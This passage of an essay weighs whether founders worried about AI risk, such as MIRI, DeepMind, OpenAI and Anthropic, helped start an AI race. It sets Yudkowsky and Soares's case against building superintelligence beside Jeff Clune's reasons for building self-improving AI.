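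None of the three meets the conditions MIRI set in 2017. They cannot explain what each part of their models is doing, and their leads are so short that they would lose them if they spent much time on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed shared standards and limits, which suggests they do not expect to solve the problem just by staying ahead.

### Whether it matters who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the idea of letting responsible people build superintelligence first. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make an AI want what its builders want, so the builders' good intentions make no difference. The reactor at Chernobyl was well understood, and its operators had a safety manual, though they ignored it. AI engineers have neither that understanding nor a manual,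 and they cannot learn by trial and error if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

Jeff Clune of Recursive Superintelligence has also worried about the risks for more than a decade. Clune co-wrote a paper in *Science* asking humanity to prioritize AI safety, and describes losing sleep over the question. But Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and give everyone a personal education for almost nothing. Clune's other reason for building self-improving AI is that somebody will build it anyway. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for MIRI in 2013, when he saw nobody else dealing with the problem.

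The two sides disagree about whether careful development can make enough difference. Careful training has made current models much less likely to do harm in tests, so builders' choices can matter. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence, for which nobody has a comparable test. If they are right, Clune's company adds another source of danger. Clune promises to increase the company's safety work as AI becomes more powerful, but names no result that would make the company stop.

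They also disagree about whether AI is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares think that stopping its development is possible, and might not be very hard, once world leaders understand the danger. Developers who call AI inevitable and then build it help make their prediction come true. But if one company withdrew, that would not prove the prediction wrong, because its rivals could carry on.

### What a handful of cases can show about cause

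DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI, and all three ended up in a race. Three cases are too few to show that trying to build safe AI first causes races. If each company had an independent 50% chance of ending up in one, all three would do so one time in eight.

These are also closer to one case than to three independent ones. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The companies recruited from the same small group of researchers, and people at all three read many of the same arguments.

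The best evidence about cause therefore comes from particular decisions. Altman's email shows that fear of Google's lead was among his reasons for starting OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have partly meant to tease a critic, but Legg's story also suggests that Yudkowsky had this effect. Both accounts fit Byrnes's view that Yudkowsky sped up AI by talking about it, and neither suggests that anyone feared MIRI would build AGI first.

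It is much harder to say what would have happened without MIRI. The neural network boom began in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest. They did not need MIRI for that, and companies would have wanted the technique anyway. MIRI may have caused the race to start some years earlier, or it may mainly have influenced who took part.

Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not start as safety projects, and all three have built strong models that follow closely behind the leaders. Profit and national rivalry can evidently keep a race going without any argument about safety, though some of these developers might have started later if OpenAI had not shown them what was possible.
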